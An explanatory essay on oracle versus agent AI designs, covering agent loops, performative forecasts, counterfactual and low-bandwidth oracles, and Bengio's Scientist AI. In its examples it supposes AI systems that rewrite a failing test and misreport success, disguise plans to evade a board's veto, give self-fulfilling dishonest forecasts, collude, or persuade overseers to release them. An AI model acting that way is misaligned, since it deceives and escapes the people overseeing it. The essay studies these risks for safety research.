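# Oracle AI versus agent AI as a safety strategy, and whether an outer loop makes reasoning easier to monitor

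## Oracles, agents and outer loops

Oracle AI is a proposal to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by building oracles, which only answer questions, instead of agents, which are roughly systems that pursue goals. An oracle does not send emails, run programs or operate machines. People read its answers and decide what to do.

Most agents that companies already sell consist of a language model and a fairly short program, the outer loop, which repeatedly calls the model and carries out the instructions in its output. Defenders of a rival view hold that such an agent can be safer than one whose whole behaviour comes from a single training process, because its plans and memory pass through text that people can read and edit.

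### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that can act in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would have great power to steer the future towards its goals, even flawed ones. Controlling such a system in general had proved harder than expected. They found considerable difficulties even in the narrower case of an oracle, and the paper analyses and criticises several methods of controlling one.

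Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) places the oracle among several "castes" of AI, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* summarise. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. If someone wanted a bridge, an oracle would provide drawings and a genie would build it. A sovereign might already have been running the region's roads for years and decide by itself that a bridge was needed. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow but superhuman oracle, and a commenter on the notes suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns.

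Bostrom thought the castes differ as approaches to control rather than in what they can ultimately do, since each could more or less emulate the others. He also thought their order of safety was less obvious than it looks, but he made one point in the oracle's favour: if a genie has to be physically confined, it might have been better to build an oracle and ask it for blueprints. The boundaries between the castes are also blurry. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie.

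Tool AI is a looser idea. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012, using Google Maps as his model. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, reproduces the passage. The route planner scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can take or ignore, and the user can also change the settings. Karnofsky described the underlying program as two steps. It first calculates which action A gives the highest value of some parameter P on the data it has, then shows the user a summary of what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent has the same first step but then executes A. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps.

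Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles as people then discussed them, which he took to be goal-driven systems confined to a box. Bostrom defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", while some commenters meant only something that waits for input and does nothing by default. On Bostrom's account, an oracle may be a tool, but it may also be a rational agent that can act only through its answers. A system can therefore be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes the channel through which it affects the world and "agent" describes how it arrives at its outputs.

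### What makes a system an agent

In an agent, training, a search at the moment of use, or both select outputs based on the outcomes they bring about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts a similar idea in terms of behaviour, attributing agency to a system that consistently steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program that reaches checkmate against many different opponents meets this test, whether or not it wants anything.

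Bengio and colleagues (2025) aim to build a predictor with no stake in outcomes, which they call Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to the system) and goal-directedness. In their account, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, has no such preference if its training score is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category.

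Suppose an email is spam with true probability q and the classifier reports p. Its expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = q, so training pushes the report towards the true probability. If the makers instead give double weight to the score on spam emails, the expected score becomes 2q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the best report is p = 2q/(1 + q). An email with an even chance of being spam now gets 67%. Bengio and colleagues would say that this classifier has a preference.

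They apply the same test to language models. A model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by their definition, but developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it on instructions and human ratings of answers. Even without this training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and let other software act on the output.

### A language model in a loop

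A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software turns the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. One run of the network over those numbers is called a forward pass. In an ordinary model, each pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a page of prose takes several hundred forward passes.

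A forward pass adds only a token to the text and leaves no readable record of the arithmetic that produced it. (Software often stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.) Hard problems may need more steps than fit into one pass. A model can spread the steps over several passes by writing down intermediate results, since whatever it writes becomes input to every later pass. The text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. For example, given 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it answers 408.

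So far the model only produces text. The scaffold is all the code around it: the prompts, the tools, any memory, the checks on its output, and the outer loop, which repeatedly calls the model, carries out what it asks for and feeds the result back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. Stripped to its essentials, such a loop looks like this:

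```
history = instructions + tool_list + user_request
while True:
    reply = model(history)            # many forward passes, one per token
    history = history + reply
    if reply has no tool call:
        return reply                  # control goes back to the user
    result = run(reply.tool_call)     # ordinary code acts, not the network
    history = history + result
```

Take an invented task. A company's billing program crashes on 29 February because of a fault in a package called datelib, and a user asks the agent to update the package. ("Turn" here means one trip round the loop. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply.)

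On the first turn, the history contains the instructions, the list of tools and the request. The model writes a short plan to find the installed version, install a fixed one and run the tests, then adds a tool call to get the version numbers. The program runs the command and appends the result, which shows that 2.3.0 is installed and that 2.3.1 and 3.0.0 both contain the fix. The history now includes the plan, the command and the result, but not any other plans to which the network gave some probability.

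On the second turn, the model receives the whole history, including the plan. It writes that 2.3.1 is the smaller change and calls the program to install it and run the tests. The program adds the results to the history. The installation worked and 41 of 42 tests passed, but a test of an invoice date failed. Anyone reading the history can see the choice and the stated reason. But the computation that selected 2.3.1 took place inside the forward passes, and the written reason may or may not match it. For example, the network may have just learned to pick the first version in a list.

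On the third turn the model writes that the failing test expects the old, wrong date. Instead of making a tool call, it tells the user that the package is now at 2.3.1 and that one test looks out of date, and asks whether it should correct the test. The loop then ends. The model could also have rewritten the test without asking and reported that everything passed. The history would then contain the edit as a tool call, whether or not the model had explained it honestly.

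In this loop, only the history carries over from one turn to the next. Codex works in much the same way, sending the whole conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to have stored the last one. But some of the history may be unreadable. In Bolin's example, Codex receives the model's reasoning as an encrypted block with a short summary in plain words, and OpenAI's server decrypts the block. Each call can take in only a limited amount of text, so once a conversation passes a set length below that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list. The list includes another encrypted item, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. If the package update ran this way, the user would see all the commands and results but only a summary of the reasoning.

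### What training rewarded, and how people use the output

People arguing about whether a system is "really" an agent often conflate what its training rewarded with what people or programs do with its outputs. One may suggest that the system is an agent while the other suggests that it isn't.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and everything else. The commenter wrote that it would be easy to train a program to classify chess moves by quality, and that such a program is an agent only because someone labels its outputs "moves" rather than "classifications". This seems right as a point about how the program is used. If someone adds a line of code that plays the top-rated move, a good enough classifier will play towards checkmate against one opponent after another, which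 is all the behavioural definition of an agent requires.

Training still makes a difference. Suppose the person at the board always plays the second move on the list. If training rewarded the network only for grading moves correctly, it will still list the best move first, and this person will play the second-best. If training rewarded the network for winning games with this person at the board, it will learn to list the best move second. Training to win therefore makes the network's output depend on how people will respond to it, while a pure grader's output stays the same whatever people do with it.

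Karnofsky's description of the route planner fits a single driver well enough. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, considers what happens when countless drivers follow the directions. Traffic patterns change, the drivers become "appendages" of the tool, and the roads can get worse for everyone even though each driver has the best individual route (a version of Braess's paradox). The planner causes these large effects, but nothing has selected its routes for causing them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* imagined a later version that learns from the movements of all its users and gives different drivers different routes to reduce overall congestion. That planner is an agent on the definition used here, although the screen in the car may look the same.

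The hardest of these cases is a chatbot whose advice someone always follows. One participant in the Scientist AI discussion argued that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another replied that powerful agents are a worry because some process has selected their outputs to bring about particular results, even when people try to stop them, whereas an oracle's answers are selected for something like truth, regardless of what the listener will do next. The second participant set aside self-fulfilling predictions and assumed that the oracle had been built to specification. Commercial chatbots don't meet that specification, because their developers have trained them on people's ratings. A user might also ask a chatbot for code to run a robot and install it directly, in which case the advice is itself a plan of action and nobody checks it before it takes effect. A third participant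 asked whether even an oracle with a pure truth criterion might steer events when people use it this directly, and the discussion did not settle the question.

It probably helps to treat the training question as one of degree. The commenter who defended oracles in that discussion proposed a scale. At the top is a system that takes many actions a second over several years and is rewarded in training for a company's stock price. The reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models is lower on the scale, since it rewards results over shorter periods and with looser ties to the outside world. At the bottom, training scores the outputs themselves, regardless of their effects. Training could produce an agent anywhere on the scale, but the commenter thought this almost certain at the top and much less likely at the bottom.

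### Where people disagree

The oldest dispute is whether oracles are safer than agents at all. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an old objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think about a question, so just answering it already takes a powerful process of optimisation. Another objection is that an oracle's answers change what people do.

People also disagree about whether turning an oracle into an agent is trivial. The code above is only eight lines long, and Bengio and colleagues grant that their predictor could be turned into an agent by a user who repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carries out the answers. It is less clear whether the result would be as capable, or as dangerous, as a system rewarded for outcomes throughout training.

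The remaining dispute is whether the loop makes a system's reasoning easier to monitor and steer. In the package update example, a supervisor with access to the full history could read the plan after the first turn and change 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 before the third. It is much harder to find out whether the system really chose 2.3.1 because it was "the smaller change".

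## The argument for oracles, and how an oracle can still steer events

The case for building oracles instead of agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The main danger from advanced AI comes from systems whose training selected their outputs for the effects they have on the world.
2. Training selects an oracle's answers for their truth.
3. A person stands between an oracle's answer and any action.
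4. An oracle is therefore safer than an agent of similar ability.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), a paper about oracles for mathematics, relies on the third premise, since such a system can affect the world only through its user. The hope is that an oracle could then help researchers work out how to design agents safely.

The first premise is specifically about selection for effects because a system trained this way adapts to people's attempts to stop it. Suppose a company trains a system to raise its share price, and the board rejects every plan that mentions layoffs. If training continues, the system will learn to call the layoffs something else, because those plans will earn more reward. A system rewarded only for describing plans accurately would still call them layoffs.

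An oracle can also be misused. If someone asks it how to build a weapon, a true answer is dangerous because of the person who asked. Bengio and colleagues accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that bad actors could misuse their predictor, and they rely on security, law and automatic checks to prevent it. The argument for oracles therefore applies to accidents in which people lose control of an AI, but not to misuse.

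### Selecting answers for truth

How well the second premise holds depends on the training. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the scale that runs from long-term rewards down to feedback on the output alone came from Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper who posts as mattmacdermott. He was giving his own version of the case, because he thought the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than his. In his view, four things make a dangerous agent more likely:

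- the training signal depends more on outcomes
- the outcomes cover a longer period
- the feedback loop between the system and the world is tighter
- more of the world lies between the model and the outcomes that count.

The share-price system at the top of the scale is extreme on all four, with a whole economy between its outputs and its score.

Even at the bottom of the scale, developers can get an agent by training a network to copy the outputs of a system from the top. MacDermott thought this case was unrepresentative. He also could not rule out an agent forming by accident, because people understand too little about what training produces.

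Raymond Douglas raised the objection about the chess classifier, that the paper draws the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. He agreed that agency is a matter of degree and guessed that the paper's proposals all push systems toward less of it. He mainly doubted whether the proposals would still work on a system with superhuman abilities.

One of Douglas's reasons is that a system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. Some machine learning methods already depend on this. For example, a decision transformer is a network that learns from recordings of play to predict a player's next move, given the total reward the player went on to collect. If someone enters a high reward, the network predicts the moves of a player who gets it, and a program can then make those moves. Douglas also suspected that such knowledge might "jump the gap",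 so that a model trained to predict deceptive agents applies the pattern to itself.

Douglas also pointed out that several models of the world may fit all the training data and still give different answers to the questions people care about, in which case the training score doesn't distinguish between them. He argued that a superintelligent system could exploit this by choosing among those answers, and that nobody would be able to tell. This seems to me the more damaging point, since it applies even if every answer is consistent with everything people know.

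Another participant accepted that training on the output alone directly reduces agency, but asked about its indirect effects. If agency is useful for a task such as curing cancer, a pure predictor may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may bring back some of the agency. As an extreme case, the participant imagined drawing a network's weights at random until one draw scores well, which would take absurd amounts of computing power and which probably nobody thinks is safer. The argument's conclusion compares an oracle with an agent of similar ability, so it depends on the net effect on agency, which nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate.

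### Acting on an oracle's answers

MacDermott also replied to the claim that acting on an AI's advice makes it an agent. He took the claim to mean that people must either ignore an oracle completely or accept that it is as much an agent as any other system, and he thought this was clearly false.

His reason is the difference between the chess network trained to win and the one trained only to grade moves. Let r(o) be what happens after people respond to an output o. Training pushes an agent towards the output with the highest U(r(o)), where U measures how good the result is. It pushes an oracle towards the output with the highest S(o, t), where S measures how well the answer fits the truth t. Only the agent's best output depends on r. People can respond to the same oracle answer in different ways and get different results, so the answer is not steering them towards any particular result.

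Someone then compared this to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. The model together with the way people use it might be an agent even if the model alone is not. MacDermott agreed that people could get more agency out of an oracle by connecting it to the world in a loop or by asking it for plans. He thought a loop could in principle easily produce the same dangerous agency as long-term rewards, but that asking for plans was much less worrying. The other participant found this plausible but not certain.

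MacDermott's reply sets aside self-fulfilling prophecies, so it assumes that t is fixed. But when someone asks about the future, the truth may depend on how people respond to the answer, in which case the oracle's best answer depends on their response too.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Economists and computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they panic and rush to withdraw their money, and the probability is 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would therefore both be correct once people had read them.

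After the event, the makers score the oracle by its squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if there was a run and 0 if there wasn't. When p is also the true probability, the expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This comes to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the forecast of 20%, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. An oracle rewarded for realised accuracy can therefore cut its expected loss by a factor of about sixteen by announcing the panic, because the higher forecast makes the future easier to predict. It can do this without lying or caring what happens to banks. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with an expected loss of about 0.50 for the low forecast and 0.056 for the high one.

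Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother bank run, in which the probability f(p) rises gradually with the forecast p:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts are correct once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. For any forecast, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where f is short for f(p). The term (p − f)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and f(1 − f) measures how uncertain the event is. An oracle can lower its total error by making the event more certain, even if its forecast becomes less accurate. Putting some forecasts into the formula gives:

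| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

In this version, an oracle gets the best score by falsely announcing that a run is certain. Rewarding accuracy therefore leads to both a panic and a dishonest forecast.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who can't influence the event expect their best score when they report what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well in expectation. Changing to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast sometimes beats the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never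 honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

They also show that the error, meaning the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probability it produces, is at most L_f × L_G / γ. L_f measures how strongly a forecast can move the event. L_G and γ depend on the scoring rule. On a plot of an honest forecaster's expected score against its belief, L_G is the curve's greatest steepness and γ is a lower limit on how sharply it bends. As long as designers can put a limit on the forecast's influence, they can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more outcomes. In simulations of a toy setting with squared-error scoring, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

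These results apply to a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, which ordinary training does not necessarily produce. Suppose the makers of the first bank-run oracle repeatedly adjust its forecast to match what happened after the last one. If it starts at 30%, runs follow 20% of the time, so the forecast moves to 20% and stays there. If it starts at 70%, it ends up at 99%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such repeated retraining leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, as do prediction markets. The oracle then has no incentive to seek out the forecast that sets off a panic, but it may still reach that forecast if it starts too high. Scientist AI relies on a stricter property called consequence-invariance, which means that the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor training selects.

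The period over which the makers measure accuracy also matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. Such an oracle could benefit from a bank panic today because it would have fewer banks to forecast next year.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case. It models an oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises its reward. It assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release brings the greatest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give such an answer, whatever the question.

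Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, separates the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. The oracle produces an answer, and with some small probability the system hides it from everyone. This is called an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. In symbols, the reward is

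R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity someone asked about, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads o in that case, so o can't influence F. An answer that would talk its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing extra, because people only read answers whose reward is already zero.

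Suppose that in the first bank example, the probability of a run is 5% if no forecast appears, but rises to 20% once depositors read a forecast of 5%. The counterfactual oracle will report 5%, and it gains nothing from causing a panic. But that forecast is too low for the people reading it, because it gives the probability of a run when no forecast appears.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people saw a company's forecast, its profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training,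 the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not.

For warnings, people may want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a counterfactual oracle forecasts a flood, the town learns what will happen if it doesn't react, and it can build a wall. The paper also describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so real users don't lose any answers.

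A drawback of the original design is that the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, it learns from only one question in a hundred. The automatic scorer must also be safe from manipulation and able to find the correct answer without help from the oracle's readers. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been hidden. Otherwise the oracle isn't rewarded for getting the answer right.

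Armstrong and O'Rourke say that people must not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer disappears. In the bank example, suppose that all the oracles forecast 99%. When the first answer disappears, people ask a second oracle, read 99% and panic, so the first oracle gets an excellent score on its hidden forecast. If all the oracles forecast 20% instead, they get a worse score. With a second oracle available, someone nearly always reads a forecast, so the original incentive returns, and it now rewards collusion between oracles that may never have communicated. Douglas described the same weakness when he wrote that counterfactual queries basically break down in the face of collusion.

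### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The simplest list is "yes" and "no", and an oracle limited to those answers is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

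When an oracle chooses from a short list, people can ask about things that are hard to define in advance. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. It can fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better judges think its choice turned out, even if their judgement is entirely subjective. But this reward depends on the results of acting on the answer, which gives the oracle a stake in what happens to the projects and in what the judges think of them. The training therefore no longer selects for truth alone, and the design is safe because the list is short.

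Restricting the list of allowed answers does not prevent the bank run. Suppose the oracle can answer only "run" or "no run", gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and depositors respond to these answers as they did to the high and low forecasts. The expected reward is 0.8 for "no run" and 0.99 for "run", so an oracle that maximizes expected reward will answer "run", which is enough to start the panic.

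Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The question in the bank example fails this test, because "no run" would be the best answer if the oracle stayed silent, but "run" is the best answer once people read what it says. The worst questions are those where an oracle can make an unlikely event likely just by predicting it.

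The oracle's reward must also cover only one answer at a time. If the reward depended on many answers, the oracle could send a dangerous message in pieces that are each harmless. Several oracles can do the same. Suppose people believe any message of 5 bits is safe, but they need to choose between 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only score the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

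### Later scoring rules

Later researchers looked for better ways to score answers that people do read. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models yes-or-no forecasts that can influence events and that the user can audit. In this model, strictly proper scoring rules do not deter forecasters from manipulating the world, but Chan found a simple class of rules that does.

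Another approach is to ask the oracle what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast about Covid-19 that can never be right. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. Two conditional forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, stay correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects infections only through distancing and nothing else influences both distancing and infections. If people know only which things can influence which, they need a condition of this kind to be sure that a correct forecast exists.

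Conditional forecasts can still give an oracle an incentive to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen response can be scored. Suppose a central bank will lend to the troubled bank if the loan makes a run less likely. A run has probability 0.2 with the loan and 0.99 without it. If the oracle reports this honestly, the central bank lends and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.16. If the oracle instead claims that a run is certain with the loan and 99% likely without it, the central bank doesn't lend. The run almost certainly follows, and the oracle's expected squared error is only 0.0099. Nobody finds out that the claim about the loan was false, because the loan is never made. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts even when the forecasts are conditional.

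They offer two remedies. If the forecast is meant to guide a decision, the user can combine the oracle's accuracy score with a reward based on how well things turn out for the user. In the example, the oracle would get a higher reward when the bank survives. This gives the oracle a reason to be honest, but it also rewards the oracle for outcomes, which proponents of oracles wanted to avoid. If the designers leave something important out of the user's payoff, the oracle will have a reason to sacrifice it.

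The other remedy is to score only the distance between the forecast and the probability it produced. For squared error, this means rewarding a small (p − f)² and ignoring f(1 − f). In the first bank example, the forecasts of 20% and 99% would then both get a perfect score, so the oracle would gain nothing by causing a panic or by avoiding one. But nobody observes f directly. Designers can estimate (p − f)² from two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast, because the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages out to it, but a forecast about one bank on one day has only one outcome.

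*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers competition between forecasters. Suppose the central bank consults two oracles and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. If both are accurate about the loan and about doing nothing, steering the bank towards the predictable panic would improve both scores equally, so neither gains. If one lies about the loan and the bank lends anyway, the honest one gets the higher reward. The rewards always add up to zero, so the oracles can't both gain by colluding. That protection disappears if they can get something they value more from outside the score, such as the release Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about.

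### The person who reads the answer

Scoring rules can make an oracle indifferent to its readers' reactions, but the third premise also depends on how the readers behave. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to talk another into releasing it, and succeeds surprisingly often. Role-playing between people is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that a supervisor's intention to only read the answers offers little protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke also say that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, in the form of news aggregators that reinforce their readers' opinions.

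The counterfactual design removes the oracle's reward for being persuasive, but its answers can still persuade people. If an accurate forecast of a rival country's weapons programme frightens a government into attacking, the oracle has caused a war even though nothing in its training favoured one.

Plans are harder to make safe than forecasts. A true answer to "Which plan is most likely to double our profits?" is a plan selected for its effects, even if the oracle's training didn't select for effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking their predictor for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. Choosing plans with a high probability of success may work much like maximising a reward, and if the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plan most likely to succeed may exploit a loophole in them. A person still decides whether to carry out the plan, but this helps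 only if they can recognise the loophole.

Neither of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs solves this. Someone would have to carry out a counterfactual oracle's plan to score it, but nobody is allowed to read the plan. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose from plans that people have already checked. This excludes dangerous plans as long as the checkers spot them, but it also excludes any plan that nobody had thought of. Either design would also serve a criminal as well as anyone else. A counterfactual oracle could forecast when a bank's vault will be unguarded, and a low-bandwidth oracle could pick the best night for a robbery from a list.

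Readers are better off when an oracle's answer is easier to check than to find. This is one attraction of the narrow mathematical oracles in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. A separate program can check a formal proof line by line, so the reader doesn't have to trust whatever produced it. Even with these oracles, a larger AI system might exploit design flaws to manipulate the oracle's user.

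## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The designers of the counterfactual oracle assumed that it already had a goal and looked for ways to keep it harmless. Scientist AI is an attempt to train an oracle that never acquires a goal. Yoshua Bengio's group proposed it in February 2025, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without any preference about whom it hits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets out the design mathematically and argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the system.

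The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. To build the whole system, developers would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims, train the predictor on the result, train a second model to propose explanations, and put both models inside ordinary code that controls what is released.

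### Separating facts from claims

An ordinary language model learns to imitate text that people wrote for many different purposes, so it learns how people persuade and deceive each other as well as what they know. If the internet filled with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the model would learn to repeat the claim.

Contextualisation should prevent this. It turns every piece of training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Anything doubtful goes in as a communication act. Bengio and colleagues' example is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true even though the claim is false. Many such pages would teach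 the predictor about the people who write them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. Bengio (2025) called this step "truthification" in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

The predictor also has to learn which claims are true. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. X is then a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. This trains the predictor to judge plain statements even in fields where the data contain few measurements. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what people say about X.

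Bengio and colleagues specify what the contextualisation step has to achieve but don't yet give an algorithm for it, and they expect it to make occasional mistakes. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, since the predictor must train only on contextualised data.

### The posterior and its explanations

The predictor Q estimates the probability of a statement y in a context x. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior,

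P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and might give more weight to shorter ones. The data then shift the weight towards the models that explain them best.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company claiming that its product is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of such products are safe, and that companies claim safety for 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones. The claim then raises the probability that the product is safe from 50% to only 58% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)). If a laboratory then finds a fault that occurs in 10% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones, the probability falls to 13%.

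Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, not on the effects of giving an answer. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example if the data are poor.

The posterior also partly addresses Douglas's objection that several models of the world may fit all the data, which would let a superintelligent system choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, the system should average over them. If one assigns an accident a probability of 90%, the other assigns it 10%, and they have equal weight, the answer is 50%, which leaves the system no choice. But the exact posterior is usually impossible to compute in practice, and an approximation may restore some of that choice.

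For difficult questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how it would affect the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a software patch will take a billing system down. The Explainer proposes the statement "The billing system depends on the old date format." If the predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and gives an outage a probability of 80% if it is true and 5% if it is false, the answer is

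0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%.

The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results. An engineer can read the statement about the date format and check it against the code. If the statement is false, the engineer can see that the risk is only 5%.

Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the predictor the estimator, and they think only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can propose misleading arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. But the generator could still do harm by leaving something out. If it never mentions the date format, the estimator has to detect the problem without help, which is the difficulty the Explainer is meant to address.

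### What consequence-invariance forbids

A well-designed target is not enough if training also rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant. No part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This excludes:

- reinforcement learning that rewards a model for what happens after it answers
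- training on people's approval of the answers
- objectives that reward a model for its expected future performance
- choosing among saved versions of a network by their accuracy after deployment.

Choosing the most accurate version after deployment can favor a predictor whose forecasts influence the outcome, even though it resembles ordinary quality control. For example, if one version's forecast starts a bank run and comes true as a result, that version will have the better record. A company would create a similar problem if it trained five predictors and kept the one with the happiest customers, even if each training run followed the rules.

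The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can ask how likely a bank run would be if the system published a forecast of 20%, and how likely if it published 99%. They can also add what happened after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. If several forecasts would come true once published, the surrounding code picks one by a written rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm. This rule selects forecasts by their consequences, but people can read and audit it.

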